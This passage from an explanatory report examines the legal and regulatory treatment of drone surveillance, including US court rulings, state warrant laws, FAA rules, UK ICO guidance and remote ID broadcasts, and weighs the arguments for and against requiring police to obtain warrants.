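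Small drones generally fly below 400 feet, where few aircraft used to go, so residents can currently use O'Connor's test to argue against police drones. That argument will weaken as drones become common, because police could more easily defend flights over a suburb where delivery drones fly all day.

Both rulings also concerned what officers saw with the naked eye. From 305 metres, a person with good eyesight can see details about 9 centimetres across. From 120 metres, each pixel of the 20-fold zoom in the earlier examples covers 2.7 millimetres, which is about 30 times finer. In *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), the Court ruled that police needed a warrant to aim a thermal camera at a house, partly because the public did not generally use such devices. The ruling protects the inside of a home from a police drone's thermal camera, but not somebody crossing a field at night.

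*Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the phone-location case that helped end Baltimore's aerial programme, limits how long police can track people without a warrant. But the Supreme Court held only that obtaining seven days of phone records was a search, and said it was not questioning ordinary tools such as security cameras. The appeal court's Baltimore ruling binds federal courts in only five states. A drone that tracks everyone in a square for 20 minutes falls between *Riley* and *Carpenter*, and neither ruling settles whether that is a search.

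Courts are only starting to apply these rulings to drones. Karp (2026), in *Are New Police Drone Programs A Big Help Or Big Brother?*, describes a Michigan case in which a township photographed a couple's property with a drone and used the pictures against them in a civil suit. The state's Supreme Court allowed the pictures because the rule that excludes illegally gathered evidence doesn't apply in such cases. It did not decide whether the flight was an unreasonable search. In *State v. McKelvey* (2024), Alaska's Supreme Court held that the state constitution requires police to get a warrant before photographing the land around a home from the air with a zoom lens. The residents suing Sonoma County over its inspection drones also rely on a state constitution, since California's expressly guarantees privacy.

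### State warrant laws and city ordinances

More than a dozen states require police to get a warrant for at least some drone flights. Minnesota requires one for police flights in general, with exceptions that include emergencies with a risk of death or injury, public events with a heightened safety risk, and filming a public area on reasonable suspicion of a crime. The state's police may not use face recognition or other biometric matching on a drone unless a warrant expressly allows it. They must delete video within seven days if it isn't part of an active investigation. Minnesota's law has no separate rule for software that detects or tracks people without biometrics.

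Other states have loosened their rules. Florida's 2013 law banned police from gathering evidence by drone without a warrant, except in cases such as imminent danger to life. A 2021 amendment allowed flights over crowds of 50 or more people, under a written policy. In 2023, Illinois allowed police drones at parades and festivals, after a gunman killed seven people at a parade in Highland Park the year before.

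Some cities, including Oakland and Seattle, require police to publish a policy and an impact report before they acquire surveillance technology, and the elected council then votes on it. These ordinances force a public debate, but the council decides whether to require blurring, short retention or a limit on tracking. The EFF's Beryl Lipton told Karp that where the rules depend on a purchase, police may avoid them by accepting a gift. San Francisco accepted $9.4 million from the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs for the centre that runs its drones. The city's police said they had worked closely with the city's lawyers on the donation and had no concerns about it.

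Private operators in the United States have fewer duties, because the country has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. State laws against voyeurism apply to some drone flights. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they scan someone's face geometry, so a security firm there would need that consent to run face recognition from a drone. The requirement would not apply to a detector that draws a box around a person without scanning the face.

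### The aviation regulator's position

The FAA regulates American airspace and has mostly left privacy to others. In 2012 it promised two members of Congress that it would consider privacy when writing its drone rules, according to Arrieta and colleagues. But when it issued its 2016 rule for small drones, it treated privacy as outside the rule's scope. In its 2020 plan for integrating drones, the agency still warned that commercial opportunities would be "very limited" if people feared for their safety and privacy.

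According to a 2023 FAA fact sheet quoted in Stanley's ACLU paper *Drones For Them But Not For Us?* (2026), federal law would very likely override a citywide drone ban meant to protect privacy, but a city has a better chance of restricting low flights over places such as parks and schools. Stanley objects that such restrictions would not cover people's own gardens or their movements across a city. He argues that drones are more like bicycles than jetliners, so communities should be able to decide how many they accept.

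States and cities have much more freedom to control their own police. In 2015 the FAA listed a warrant requirement for police drones among the laws that states could normally pass.

The FAA's rule on routine drone flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108, was still not final on 3 December 2026. Ryan (*FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, 2026) reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held it since 10 July, and that the legal deadline was 7 December. The FAA's proposal, published in August 2025, would let operators who meet the conditions fly beyond sight without applying for individual waivers. It would also require some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position to give way to drones, and have private companies coordinate drone traffic. According to Stanley, the FAA has refused to address the risk that companies with large fleets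 will collect video of people along their routes.

### Britain's advice on recording and blurring

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, so British operators have similar duties on legal basis, design and impact assessment. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces them. According to the ICO's *Commercial use of drones*, organisations that can't avoid recording people "could consider" blurring them, as street-view services do. Blurring is therefore optional, but an operator that doesn't blur still has to show that its other safeguards are adequate.

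The ICO gives firmer advice on recording, saying that operators should consider switching it on and off as appropriate and should not record continuously unless that is necessary and proportionate. A delivery drone that needs live video to land would therefore have little reason to store video of the whole flight. The page does not cover drones used mainly for surveillance, and the ICO refers their operators to its general guidance on video surveillance.

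In the *Bridges* case, South Wales Police scanned the faces of passers-by, compared them with a watchlist and immediately deleted the data of anyone who didn't match. British courts accepted that this still interfered with the right to private life. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found the scanning unlawful, partly because officers had too much freedom to choose whom to put on the list and where to use the cameras. The case is only indirect evidence about drones, because the cameras were on a van and at a fixed site. But it suggests that a police drone that scans faces onboard and overwrites each frame would still need a clear legal basis. It doesn't settle whether the same is true of a detector that never measures a face.

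### What a remote identification broadcast tells people

Remote identification, or remote ID, is often compared to a number plate for drones. In the United States, most drones that need registration have to broadcast a short radio message about once a second, usually over Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. A person nearby can receive it with a phone app. The message contains:

- a serial number or a temporary session number
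- the drone's position, height and speed
- the position of the control station, or of the take-off point for older drones with an add-on transmitter
- the time and, for drones with built-in remote ID, whether there is an emergency

The broadcast doesn't name anyone. It has no field for the purpose of the flight, the camera, the software or the organisation that ordered the flight. The FAA keeps the register that links a serial number to an owner, and it shares those details with police but not the public. Someone might guess that a drone belongs to the police if its control station is at a police building, but not if the pilot is working from a van.

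The ICO illustrates the problem with a fictional festival-goer called Priya. A drone hovers over her group's tents, and she can't tell from the app that it is working for the festival, because the organiser hired a separate company to fly it. That company is the operator, so Priya wouldn't learn who ordered the flight even if remote ID named the operator. But the organiser would normally be responsible for the footage under data protection law, because it decided why and how to film. Priya would need the organiser's name to ask for a copy or request deletion.

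Drones in the EU also broadcast the operator's registration number through remote ID, which helps authorities but doesn't tell a passer-by the operator's name. The ICO suggests that remote ID could include the type of sensors on board and help people find the responsible organisation's privacy policy. Some countries use tiered access, which gives the public basic information and police or safety inspectors more. Britain was still exploring remote ID when the ICO wrote its page, but the Civil Aviation Authority has since started to phase in a requirement, beginning in January 2026 with drones that carry a UK class mark.

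### Should police need a warrant?

Civil liberties groups want warrants and other limits because a drone can see places that an officer on the street can't. Lipton told Karp that a police officer isn't allowed to look into her backyard at will, so a drone shouldn't be either. Stanley fears that cameras will follow people from when they leave home until they return, and that police will store the results.

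Police and manufacturers argue that strict limits would cost time and sometimes lives. Matt Rabe, an inspector in Brooklyn Park, Minnesota, said drones help officers do more with less and give them better information. Las Vegas police reported finding a missing child in January 2026 with a drone's thermal camera. Keith Kauffman of Flock Safety, like Skydio, said drones need fewer operators. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects routine long-distance flights to help with infrastructure inspection, logistics, and emergencies.

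A warrant requires probable cause to believe that police will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. A drone responding to an emergency call often takes off before anyone knows whether there has been a crime. The lawyer for the publisher who sued Chula Vista argued for this reason that its drone videos could not all be investigative records, since a call might be about a cat in a tree. For the same reason, no judge could issue a warrant for many of these flights, so a law requiring warrants without exception would prohibit them.

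Warrant laws for drones normally exempt emergencies, so the search for a missing child is a weak argument against them. The laws would restrict police more on routine calls, such as complaints about loud music, where they might have to send an officer instead of a drone. Warrants suit planned surveillance better. Sonoma County's inspectors, for example, were looking for unpermitted buildings and could have waited for a judge to review a warrant application, because the buildings would still have been there.

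Limits on drones can also restrict the people they are meant to protect. Stanley supports local control over flights but warns that police and federal agencies are gaining broad powers to ban or seize private drones, including those that journalists and residents use to record police conduct. He criticises a February 2026 order that treated flights over moving immigration-enforcement vehicles as violations of national defence airspace.

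Brooklyn Park started its first-responder drone programme in January 2026 under Minnesota's warrant law and seven-day deletion rule, so police can run these programmes under such a law. But one new programme isn't enough to tell how many useful flights the law prevents, or whether officers interpret its exceptions so broadly that it prevents very few.
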